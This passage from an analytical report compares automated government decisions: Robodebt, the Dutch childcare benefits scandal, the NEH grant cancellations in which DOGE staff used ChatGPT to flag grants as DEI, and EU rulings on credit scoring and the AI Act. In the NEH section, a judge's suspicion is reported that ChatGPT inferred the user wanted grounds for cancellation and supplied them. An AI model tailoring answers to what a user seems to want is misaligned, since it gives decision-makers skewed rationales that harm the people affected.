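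A small mistake could leave a family with a large debt because of how the authority recovered money. For example, a family with childcare costs of 12,000 euros a year and a benefit covering five-sixths of them would receive 10,000 euros in advance. If the authority asked for proof and the parents could document payments of only 11,500 euros, a proportionate approach would entitle them to five-sixths of that amount, about 9,583 euros, and they would repay 417 euros. Under the authority's all-or-nothing rule, they would be entitled to nothing and have to repay all 10,000 euros, because they had not proved that they had paid the full cost.

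The score mattered because it selected families for scrutiny, but the recovery rule turned minor faults into enormous debts. The score did not select all the affected families. A fraud team also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency. In August 2017, the Dutch National Ombudsman criticised one such operation, which involved more than 200 families. A perfectly fair model would have spread the checks more evenly, but any family with a gap in its paperwork would still have faced the same demand.

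Parents could object to the authority, then appeal to a district court and finally to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes. For years the Division held that the legislation required full repayment, whether or not the result was proportionate, and district courts generally followed it. A parent could present all her invoices at a hearing before independent judges and still lose, because the judges agreed that a missing payment cancelled the whole benefit.

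The Division changed its interpretation on 23 October 2019, holding that the authority could take account of the costs parents had proved and had to weigh the consequences of its demands. Parliament had not amended the provisions in the meantime, so the judges could probably have adopted this reading earlier. The Division later acknowledged that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long, and its president apologised.

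In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month. It had already promised at least 30,000 euros to each parent it recognised as a victim, well above what most members of the Australian class action received. Roughly 70,000 parents applied for recognition before the deadline at the end of 2023, and officials have accepted more than half. The data protection authority also fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, though the money stayed within the state.

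### Correcting a case and correcting a system

Australia's tribunal system, set up in the 1970s, had two purposes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes Gerard Brennan, a former chief justice, as saying that tribunal appeals should bring better justice in individual cases and improve agencies' original decisions. Appeals against Robodebt debts brought better justice to several hundred people but did not improve the agency's original decisions.

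A tribunal can correct a case if it has the facts and the power to replace the decision, but correcting a system requires someone to notice that many cases share a fault, find the other people affected and make the agency change its method. With human officials, these tasks overlap to some extent. If a tribunal tells an official that he has been misreading payslips, he may read the next one differently, and his colleagues may hear about it. A ruling has no such direct effect on a program, and this one was still dividing people's income by 26 the day after Carney's ruling.

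The Royal Commission concluded that the chance of individual review "could make no impression" on a systemic failure of this scale. That is true of the appeals as they worked then, but they still produced several hundred written opinions in which independent lawyers identified the fault, most of them at very little cost to the government. These opinions were about the best information the agency could have had on whether its program was lawful.

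When an agency loses on a point of law that affects other people, it should either appeal within the deadline or apply the ruling to all of them. The Federal Court made a similar point when it approved the class action settlement, saying that people could have avoided much of the hardship if the government had heeded the tribunal or taken the question to a court. A single tribunal member may be wrong, and about 114 decisions did go the other way, but the government should have responded to that disagreement by appealing rather than choosing the more convenient answer.

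The same rule would not have helped Dutch parents, because the authority was winning its cases. The Council of State published its decisions, district judges read them, and the law was consistent throughout the country. Individual rulings therefore affected the wider system, which they had not done in Australia, and a harsh interpretation of the law reached every family. A parent's lawyer who studied the published cases would have learned that an appeal was probably hopeless.

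The Dutch judges heard the parties and were independent of the tax authority. They failed because they repeatedly accepted the authority's view that the law left no choice, without asking whether parliament could have intended to take 10,000 euros from a family over a missing 500. Better records would not have helped much. A court that defers to the agency on the decisive question approves the decision without checking it, and may make matters worse because the agency can cite that approval when somebody complains.

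Judges who see one case at a time may also struggle to recognise an unreasonable rule. A parent with a large debt and incomplete papers can look careless or even dishonest to a judge who doesn't know that several thousand others have the same problem, which suggests a fault in the rule. In both countries some people, mostly inside the agencies, could see how many cases there were, but neither country gave judges a regular way to get those figures.

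### Reforms since the scandals

Australia replaced its tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal in October 2024. Speaking about the bill in March 2024, Kyrou named five changes meant to prevent another Robodebt. The new tribunal's leaders must look for systemic problems and report them to ministers and agencies. The tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant legal conclusions, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. A new panel of senior members can decide important questions, and other members must consider its decisions in similar cases. The bill also revived the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that monitors how agencies make decisions and had lost its funding in 2015, the year Robodebt began.

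Kyrou is confident that together these measures would prevent a similar failure, and he would like to think that they would have led the tribunal to act on Robodebt by March 2017. Carney's ruling would probably have been published, and the president could have sent the next such case to the senior panel. Kyrou admits that the department could still have avoided a decision by offering the recipient a favourable settlement, as it tried to do with Masterton. Even then, the president could have alerted ministers and the Council. But newspapers were already full of complaints about Robodebt at the beginning of 2017 and ministers chose to defend it, so a letter from the tribunal might not have changed their minds.

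The first signs are mixed. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services recalculated debts affected by income apportionment, a different method of dividing wages between fortnights. In October the department announced that it would follow its own interpretation of the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought this important enough to examine separately. The department's response resembles what happened after Carney's ruling, except that this time the department made its position public, so people with similar debts could learn of the dispute and use the ruling in their own appeals.

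Agencies also still have trouble learning from the cases they lose. The Ombudsman examined four agencies and found that they often left appeals to in-house lawyers, with little attention from senior managers. Well over a year after the Royal Commission, Services Australia, the renamed Department of Human Services, had no agency-wide strategy for learning from appeals. Its decisions led to 9,068 tribunal cases in eleven months, too many to rely on someone happening to notice the important ones.

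The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. Agencies would have to tell people in plain language when they automate decisions, offer a clear way to seek review, and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. A separate body would monitor and audit the programs. The government first said it would consider both the framework and the audit body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, and it opened a public consultation on the framework in November 2024. Parliament has passed a narrower privacy law. From 10 December 2026, it requires agencies and many companies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they automate.

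An auditor with the power to inspect the Robodebt program could have done more than a notice in a privacy policy. A notice would not have stopped the scheme, since everybody knew it was automated. With a few hundred files and the matching payslips, the auditor could have repeated the department's own 2014 comparison and published the result. The auditor would need the right to take documents directly from the agency's systems, because officials can withhold documents from an investigator, as they did from the Ombudsman.

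The Dutch reforms deal first with harsh rules. In 2020 parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits law, which lets the authority depart from the rules when they would produce a very unfair result, and it allowed proportionate recovery. In 2024 the government consulted on a broader amendment to the general law on administrative decisions, meant to give agencies and judges more room to consider proportionality. Dutch agencies have also published descriptions of many of their algorithms in a national register since December 2022. European law separately gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions.

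The register might have led a journalist or researcher to ask why nationality affected a childcare application, but only if the entry listed the factors the model used and someone outside the agency read it. The hardship clause would have helped parents more directly, but it depends on an official or judge who is willing to use it. Recipients in Australia would not have needed such a clause, because the law already supported them.

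## Language models in US agencies and the record of reasons

The Robodebt program gave welfare recipients a figure and left them to disprove it. A language model can add a sentence of explanation to every case, which looks much more like the reasons courts expect from a government agency. In spring 2025 two US officials used ChatGPT this way when they cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over 100 million dollars, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). The NEH is a federal agency that funds research, archives and museum projects. Scholars and writers sued, and federal judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

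### One question about each grant

Congress gave the NEH's chairperson the power to award grants, but the chairperson normally has to wait for advice from a council of 26 private citizens. Outside experts and staff assess each application before the council does. The agency rarely cancels a grant. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could remember only "a couple" of cancellations, and in those he described, the grantees had broken the terms.

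In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each grant awarded under President Biden as having a high, medium or low connection to these subjects, or as "not applicable". On 12 March the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group that Trump had created. Neither had worked in government or administered grants before that year. Fox searched the grants that staff had rated "not applicable" for more to cancel.

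He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from the staff's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in fewer than 120 characters, beginning with yes or no. He did not define DEI, and he later admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications, so they had no more information than ChatGPT did to check its answers.

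ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to change their building codes, a scholarly edition of ancient Roman laws, and the digitisation of old Boston Pops concerts. McMahon suspected that the program had inferred from Fox's repeated requests that he wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and had supplied those grounds. The wording of the question may be enough to explain the answers. Nearly every humanities project involves a culture or a group of people, so the words "at all" in the question make yes a defensible answer almost every time. Somebody could test this by resubmitting the descriptions with a stricter question, such as whether a project's main purpose is to promote DEI, and counting how many answers change.

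Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, had legal authority over the grants. Fox gave him a spreadsheet with a column headed "DEI Rationale", but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the entries. On 1 April McDonald asked Fox by email to spare the projects whose rationale showed no connection with DEI, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Fox then sent cancellation letters from an address outside the agency, with McDonald's typed signature. Only about 40 of the Biden-era grants were kept.

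McDonald had the legal power to decide which grants to cancel, and his name was on the letters. Under oath, however, he disagreed with several of the rationales and did not know why Fox had listed some grants for cancellation and left out similar ones. Fox, who had no legal power to cancel grants, could explain how he had made the list.

In one version of the letter, Fox told grantees that their grants no longer served the agency's priorities, that they materially failed to comply with their terms, and that the agency was redirecting the money to the president's agenda. He did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. DOGE had not checked whether any grantee had broken the terms. A scholar who believed the letter might have collected receipts and progress reports to show that she had complied, but they would not have addressed the actual reason. The one-line rationale, which already existed when Fox sent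 the letter, would have been much easier to attack. The editors of the Roman laws, for example, could have answered theirs in an afternoon.

### The administrative record

When someone sues a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies act, the court normally reviews only the administrative record, which consists of everything the agency's decision-makers directly or indirectly considered. The agency compiles this record, so its opponents depend on the agency to hand over the documents that hurt its case.

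The government first gave the court 27 documents, all from the NEH, none of which showed how the grants had been selected. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this could not be the whole record and ordered the government to complete it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which gave the grantees their first access to the material on ChatGPT and on Fox's earlier keyword searches. Fox had searched for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality" and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

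The extra documents and testimony changed the outcome of one claim. Earlier in 2025, when she had little more than the letters, McMahon held that the grantees were unlikely to prove that DOGE had exceeded its powers. After reviewing the full record, she found that no reasonable person could conclude that DOGE had acted within them.

ChatGPT's outputs belonged in the record because Fox copied them into the spreadsheets he used to choose grants. There are also reasons to include the prompt, although an agency might argue that it resembles a search query, which officials do not usually file. Readers need the question to interpret a yes, since a project that relates "at all" to DEI may have nothing to do with promoting it. The prompt was also the closest thing DOGE had to a written rule, and Fox applied it to grant after grant.

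The case is harder when an official asks a chatbot to find weaknesses in a draft and then ignores the reply. Agencies can often withhold internal drafts and discussions so that staff can speak freely, and the same argument could cover that exchange. A workable rule might be to keep the prompt and output whenever an official uses them to sort cases or passes them to anyone else, both of which Fox did.

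### Chenery and reasons made in advance

An agency must also defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time. The Supreme Court established this in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), where the Securities and Exchange Commission had relied on earlier court rulings that did not support its decision. The Court refused to uphold the decision on better grounds that the Commission had not used. As Brandes explains in *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a preprint on what decision records must contain, the Court restated the rule in 2020. An agency may later elaborate on its original reason but may not add a new one.

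The Chenery rule stops an agency's lawyers from inventing reasons after a lawsuit begins, but an official can use a language model to invent them beforehand. Fox testified that he used ChatGPT to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI, and that he was looking for more grants to terminate. The resulting rationales came before the cancellations, so they would pass a test based only on dates, even though they justified something he was already trying to do.

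The Supreme Court's 2019 decision on the US census, *Department of Commerce v. New York*, fits this problem better. The Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question because the evidence showed it was contrived. McMahon relied on the case when she explained why the NEH record needed more documents. But to show that a reason is contrived, litigants need evidence of what the officials were really doing, and another old rule limits how litigants can get it.

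### Morgan and questions to officials

The Morgan cases concerned the rates the Secretary of Agriculture set for livestock traders in Kansas City. In 1936 the Supreme Court held that the person who decides must consider the evidence, although subordinates may sift it first. Five years later, in *United States v. Morgan*, it held that the traders' lawyers should not have questioned the Secretary about how he had studied the file and reached his decision, just as they could not have questioned a judge. Courts allow such questioning mainly when there is strong evidence of bad faith or when the agency has left no explanation they can review.

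Under the two rulings, an official must consider the case personally, but a court will usually presume that the official did so and will not let anyone question the official about it. This creates a difficulty when AI is involved, because the presumption was more reasonable when somebody had to read a file to write a plausible explanation of it.

In the NEH case, Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson all gave sworn testimony before the ruling. It established, as the documents could not, that McDonald had not known about ChatGPT and that Fox and Cavanaugh had read only the short descriptions. On 31 March Fox had emailed McDonald that they were "getting pressure from the top", and a judge with only the emails might well have believed it. But Cavanaugh testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to hurry McDonald along.

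Morgan gives little reason to keep a prompt or an output secret, because disclosing them doesn't require an official to describe his thoughts. A court could also learn much about human oversight without asking what anyone was thinking. If the agency's software logged which documents the official opened, how long he spent on them and which of the model's answers he changed, the log would show whether he could have considered the case. It would help an honest official as much as the person challenging him. Brandes cites the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe's related point that the law may need a way for officials to show that they did not simply adopt an automated output.

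### The court's answer to "ChatGPT did it"

McMahon ruled for the grantees in May 2026. She held that the cancellations violated constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, because recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether her court could hear such claims over cancelled grants. Her final judgment therefore does not rest on Chenery, although much of the evidence supporting the judgment came from the dispute over the administrative record.

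This probably helped the grantees. When an agency loses under Chenery, the court usually sends the decision back, and the agency may reach the same result with better reasons. The Securities and Exchange Commission did that, and the Supreme Court upheld its second attempt in 1947. With a language model, an agency could write 1,400 better reasons in a day. According to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026), McMahon instead permanently barred the administration from terminating the grants.

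The government's lawyers had argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any sorting of grants by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government’s chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and the government could not name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. Fox also defended some of the rationales in his testimony. Asked why a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans during Reconstruction counted as DEI, he replied that it was "focused on a singular race".

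The prompt, the list and the letters could all be traced to the same two people, so there was no responsibility gap. The case would have been harder if Fox had asked a neutral question and the model had rated projects about Black history lower. An official who neither wanted nor noticed that pattern has no discriminatory purpose, which American equal protection law often requires. A court could still fault the agency for failing to test the program, but it would need a different legal basis.

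The grantees waited 13 months for the ruling. William Goldstein, who was writing a biography of the playwright Larry Kramer, was due his last $10,000 in July 2025. The NEH had required Elizabeth Kadetsky to take a year's leave from her university to write a book about a temple theft, but she lost the grant a month before the leave began. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that Judge McMahon ordered the government to withdraw its letters but did not require it to pay immediately.

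### What a sufficient record holds

Brandes calls a decision record sufficient if it is true and if a reader with only the record and the documents it cites can explain the decision, tell how far anyone may rely on it, derive it again, and challenge it. If nobody can derive the decision again, the record has to state why. A complete and honest record of a bad decision is still sufficient, and is the best thing to bring to an appeal.

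When an agency uses a language model in a decision, these four uses require at least seven items. The NEH documents and testimony covered some of them well.

| Item | What a reviewer can do with it | The NEH cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Look for missing facts | Short project descriptions, without the applications |
| Model version | Run the same program again | The ruling's account of the process gives only the name ChatGPT |
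| Prompt | See which question the model answered | Fox's question, with no definition of DEI |
| Output | Compare the answer with the inputs | A yes or no and a one-line rationale, kept in a spreadsheet |
| Human changes | See whether a person checked | No known case in which Fox overruled a rationale and spared the grant |
| Reasons | Contest the actual ground | Letters that gave other grounds |
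| Author | Know whom to question | McDonald's typed name on letters that Fox wrote and sent |

The model version is the easiest item to lose, because a company may withdraw a model before a lawsuit like the NEH one is over. A reviewer needs the version as well as the product name, because one name can cover several models. The reviewer also needs the settings, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. If a reviewer submitted the plastics project to the original model 20 times and got yes 11 times, the cancellation would have depended on little more than chance, and nobody could have told that from the confident sentence in the spreadsheet.

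An agency that uses a public chatbot cannot keep a copy of the model. It could require its supplier by contract to keep each version available until the deadline for appeals has passed. Otherwise, it should keep every output and admit that no one can repeat the run. Either way, it needs a record of why a person accepted the answer.

### How people game a record

People who know their records will be reviewed have a motive to make them look good. Brandes cites a survey by Chappidi and colleagues, who asked 100 practitioners about record-keeping meant to support accountability. Most of those who said the record-keeping had changed their organisation thought the change was positive. But some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, put events in favourable categories or falsified entries. The survey is evidence that this happens, but it relies on what people chose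 to report, so it cannot show how often.

Software that checks whether a record is complete does not solve the problem. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records, each with a single defect, and ran them through a validator for a record format that he had designed earlier. The validator rejected every version with a missing required field and accepted all the others. It even accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the route for a challenge were blank. Brandes also found that a false record could pass all four of the automatic checks he had devised. The tests covered one format and used defects that its designer planted, so they do not give an error rate for real agencies, but they do show that a record can pass a completeness check and still be faulty. The NEH spreadsheet had a rationale for each grant that ChatGPT flagged, and a completeness check would have passed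 the rationale for the Roman laws grant.

Real statements of reasons can contain just as little explanation. Brandes examined 25 statements that online platforms had filed under European rules on removing content, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding, so the exact number is less certain than the general impression.

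Automatic logs, which European law already requires for some AI systems, make it harder to alter an entry afterwards but are less useful against someone who prepares the entry in advance. An official could try ten prompts on a private account, find the one that produces the most refusals and run only that one on the office system. The official log would be accurate, but it would mislead a court about how he chose the prompt.

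An agency's own record also cannot prove that it is complete, a limit that Brandes takes from work by Zhao and colleagues. The first 27 NEH documents may all have been genuine, but the grantees could challenge the selection only because the court made the government search again. Similarly, the judges in Mississippi could read the withdrawn order because the state had kept a copy. In *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*, the American Historical Association, one of the plaintiffs, also alleges that the evidence revealed violations of federal records law.

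An outside check therefore has to start from evidence the agency did not select. An inspector could take a random sample of grantees, ask them for their letters and applications, and compare these with the agency's files. If the reason in a letter differs from the one in the spreadsheet, the inspector has found the problem without relying on anyone to admit it.

### A dossier for each AI system

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a new kind of record for AI-assisted government. Caputo argues that agencies need expertise to deal with complex technology, but that this expertise makes their work hard for courts and the public to follow. The usual remedy has been more procedure, which creates delay and paperwork. Regulators recently took three years to change one number in an air pollution standard, handling 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page introduction. Requiring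 agencies to keep everything about every prompt could easily add to this burden.

Caputo proposes documenting much of the AI at the level of the system. Each agency would keep a Model and System Dossier for every AI system it uses in its decisions. The dossier would cover the system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. It would become part of the administrative record, and the agency could reuse it in thousands of cases.

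He would also require a new public process when changing a model effectively changes the rule it applies. Suppose an agency runs 1,000 old benefit claims through an updated model and gets a different recommendation in 80, mostly because the new version no longer counts payments to relatives as childcare costs. The agency has in effect changed who qualifies without amending the regulation. Without the old version, it could not make this comparison and might not notice the change.

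Under the third part of the proposal, courts would give more weight to an agency's decisions if the agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. This would give agencies a good reason to test their programs. The Australian officials tested theirs in 2014 but ignored the result. However, an audit measures a system's average performance. A program that decides 97 per cent of 10,000 claims correctly may well pass, even though 300 people receive the wrong decision. If a court deferred to the audit in their appeals, it would be using other people's correct results as evidence against them. It would be safer for courts to defer on whether the system works in general and examine the facts of each appeal afresh.

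A dossier suits software that an agency buys, tests and then uses for years. Fox used a general-purpose chatbot within about three weeks of his first meeting at the NEH. A dossier on ChatGPT might have described it as accurate and well monitored but included nothing about his prompt. The requirement would have helped only if officials could not use an output against anyone until they had evaluated that particular use. Here the evaluation would have taken little effort, because NEH staff who knew the work had already rated the grants. Any yes from ChatGPT on a grant they had marked "not applicable" contradicted their judgment.

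Caputo also hopes that AI will make government easier to understand by translating technical material and helping courts and the public query large records. The title of Frank Pasquale's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* suggests the objection that a program can produce the words of a reason when nobody has done any reasoning. In the NEH rationales, for example, ChatGPT linked a Texas reading group to DEI because the group aimed to develop critical thinking. A person who gave that reason would have to accept that it covers almost everything the NEH funds, and explain why George Washington's papers stayed on the list of grants to keep. ChatGPT produced its rationales one at a time, and nobody had to make them consistent.

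Human officials also send out reasons nobody has thought about, but readers can usually recognise a form letter like the NEH's. The objection applies fully when an official only puts her name to a reason the model supplied, and has less force when she uses the model to explain, in plainer words, a reason she already holds and will defend.

### What memorandum M-25-21 requires

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, the day after most of the NEH cancellations took effect. In it, OMB tells agencies to adopt AI faster but sets minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, in which an AI output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to government services. Before such a use begins, the agency must test the system and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor the system, train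 its operators, maintain suitable human oversight, and seek feedback from users and the public. People harmed by a decision should have access to human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

Much depends on how "principal basis" is interpreted. Fox described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step", and an agency that wanted to avoid the extra work could describe almost any AI component that way, since a person nearly always signs at the end. How often officials override the output is a better test than how the agency describes it. If they hardly ever depart from the output, it is the principal basis for their decisions.

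The practices also cover the system much more than the individual file. An agency could test a model, train its staff and offer appeals without keeping the prompt and output behind a particular refusal. The person appealing would then have little material on which to base a challenge.

According to Caputo, the government's 2025 inventory, updated in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses of AI, of which agencies classed 445 as high-impact. These totals do not show how many of the 445 met the requirements by the deadline that month. They also depend on agencies recognising and reporting their own uses, and an official who opens a chatbot for a three-week project may not think to report it. For listed uses, agencies could show compliance fairly simply by publishing the date of each test, the number of decisions people appealed and the number a reviewer changed.

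## Credit scores and court software under European law

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union refused to treat credit scores as just a preliminary step in a lending decision when lenders nearly always follow them. Treating them that way can leave a borrower who is turned down for a poor score with nobody to question, because the bank may not know how the score was calculated and the company that calculated it may not have made the lending decision. Fox described ChatGPT's answers in a similar way in the dispute over the humanities grants, calling them an "intermediary step".

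### The score as the decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells predictions of whether consumers will pay their debts. It places a person in a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. In 2020 the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice to interpret the law.

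Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation does not define "decision", and the EU Court of Justice considered the word broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's program produced the score automatically. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low, so the score significantly affected OQ. It therefore counted as the decision, even though the lender granted or refused the loan.

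The court was also worried that, if only the bank counted as making a decision, OQ could not get an explanation of SCHUFA's method. SCHUFA would not have to give one, and the bank generally would not have the information to do so.

Under the ruling, a company in SCHUFA's position may produce such scores only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. The person must also be able to have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the result. The court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scores. Those judges had serious doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

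Human intervention is less useful when one company calculates the score and another decides on the loan. A SCHUFA employee can remove a wrong entry and recalculate the score but cannot grant the loan, so OQ would have to take the new score back to the bank.

The ruling also depends on how banks use the scores. The Court of Justice relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how strongly lenders draw on them (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants whose score is below its limit, while another refuses 60 and lends to the other 40 after checking their payslips. A score that SCHUFA sends to the first bank is a decision, even if an employee there signs whatever the score suggests. The same score sent to the second bank may be only evidence. SCHUFA would need the banks' refusal figures to tell which applies. By the same test, the risk score in Dane County,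 where the judge rejected about a quarter of the recommendations, would probably not have counted as the decision.

### An explanation for a ten-euro phone contract

The SCHUFA ruling made scoring companies responsible for giving an explanation but did not settle what it had to cover. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract at 10 euros a month after an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as unable to afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company claimed that this was a trade secret, lost in the Federal Administrative Court in October 2019, and still told her nothing more. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, the city refused because it thought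 the company had already said enough.

The company had said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal. The Vienna court that heard her next challenge suspected that the information was false and appointed an expert. The expert thought CK needed at least the personal data the company had used, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To check this information, she would also need a list of scores the company had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

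The Court of Justice recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it produced this result, but did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex formula alone nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The company also has to explain why the real assessment differed from the favourable one it sent her.

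Suppose the company told CK that her score was 540, that the operator required 600, and that two more years at the same address would have raised her score to 610. She could check how long the company thought she had lived there and correct the figure if it had missed an earlier lease. However, the company chooses which comparison to show her, and it might mention the address but leave out a factor that is harder to defend. Under the right that Stewart proposes, CK could submit her own altered versions of her data and would not depend on the company's choice.

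The Vienna court worried that a right to information would be worthless if a company could satisfy it with false information. The Court of Justice answered that a company claiming a trade secret must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's protected data, which could let the authority or court compare CK's score with those of similar customers. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret conflicted with the GDPR because it ruled out this case-by-case weighing.

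Eric Loomis would have been better off under this rule, because a European judge could at least demand to see the weights that Northpointe kept from him and from the judge who sentenced him. The judge would probably need help to understand them, as the Vienna court did, and a customer cannot argue about material that only the judge has read. The procedure is also slow. CK's dispute was over a contract worth 120 euros a year, and she had a final judgment in her favour more than five years before the Court of Justice explained what it required.

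### Proposals to change Article 22

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, left Article 22 of the GDPR unchanged. The European Commission had proposed a new wording of the article in November 2025 as part of a separate bill on data rules. Parliament and the member states' governments have to adopt that bill before the new wording can take effect.

Article 22 now gives people a right not to face solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The proposed text would instead list those same three exceptions as the grounds on which such decisions are allowed. The Court of Justice already reads Article 22 as a general ban, with exceptions, that applies even if nobody invokes it, so the change in wording matters less than it may seem.

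The proposed change on contracts is more important. It would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made the same decision. A borrower can now argue that a bank did not need to automate a refusal because a clerk could have handled it. Under the proposal, that argument would fail, but she could still contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

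### Software that helps a judge

Article 22 fits poorly when a judge reads a program's draft, changes one sentence and signs it, because a human has taken part. A litigant could argue by analogy with SCHUFA that the judge follows the drafts so closely that each draft is the real decision, but would need evidence about many other cases. The AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in August 2024, avoids this difficulty because it regulates certain tools according to their intended purpose, even if a human always decides.

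Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, to which most of the Act's duties apply. The list includes AI systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to specific facts. It also covers similar tools used in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, limits this second category to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. It also states that AI may support judges but the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity".

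A court that hears many disputes about tenants' deposits might buy a program that extracts the facts from each claim, finds similar earlier cases, and proposes paragraphs for the judgment. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of worked examples, classifies a nearly identical tool as high-risk. The developer cannot avoid this classification by assessing the three functions separately, because their combined output may influence the judgment. A program that only extracted and grouped the facts could qualify for an exemption because that task is preparatory.

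This exemption, in Article 6(3) of the Act, also covers narrow procedural tasks and tools that improve work a human has already finished. The Commission says a program that sorts new claims into contract or inheritance cases is exempt, but not if it also recommends whether the court should admit them. A proofreading tool is exempt, as is a program that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and points out facts the draft does not address, provided it does not suggest how to resolve them. Some tools fall outside the high-risk listing altogether, including those that transcribe speech, assign cases by workload and specialisation, or build a chronology from the evidence.

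The Commission leaves programs that compile chronologies out of the high-risk category because they draw no conclusions, but this leaves a wide gap. If the taxi applicant's case reached a court that used such a program, the timeline might include the letter opening proceedings against her and omit the letter that dropped them. The judge could easily be misled. The Commission accepts that a tool that selects the key arguments from a transcript might be high-risk, and a program that compiles a chronology also selects what to include. The Commission's treatment of case assignment is similarly generous, given the legal challenge to Poland's allocation system.

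There is still a good reason to exempt some tools. A program that checks a draft for missed facts might have found the second letter, and a court is more likely to buy one if its developer does not have to go through the full high-risk procedure. Narrowing the exemption for tools that condense or select evidence would keep that advantage.

The developer decides whether its own tool is exempt. It has to document its assessment before selling the tool and register the tool in an EU database, and national authorities can ask for the assessment. The July 2026 amendments shortened the registration form, removing, among other entries, the developer's short summary of why the tool is not high-risk. A lawyer who looks up the tool will therefore find which exemption the developer claims but not its reasoning. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026)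 have a section on protection against circumvention. A court that buys the three functions of the deposit program from three different companies would be a difficult case, because each company might reasonably claim an exemption.

### Duties of the developer and the court

If the deposit program is high-risk, the developer and the court have different duties. The Act calls them the provider and the deployer.

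| | Developer | Court |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assesses whether the program meets the Act's requirements, declares that it does and registers it | Assesses the effects on people's rights and registers its use |
| Logs | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
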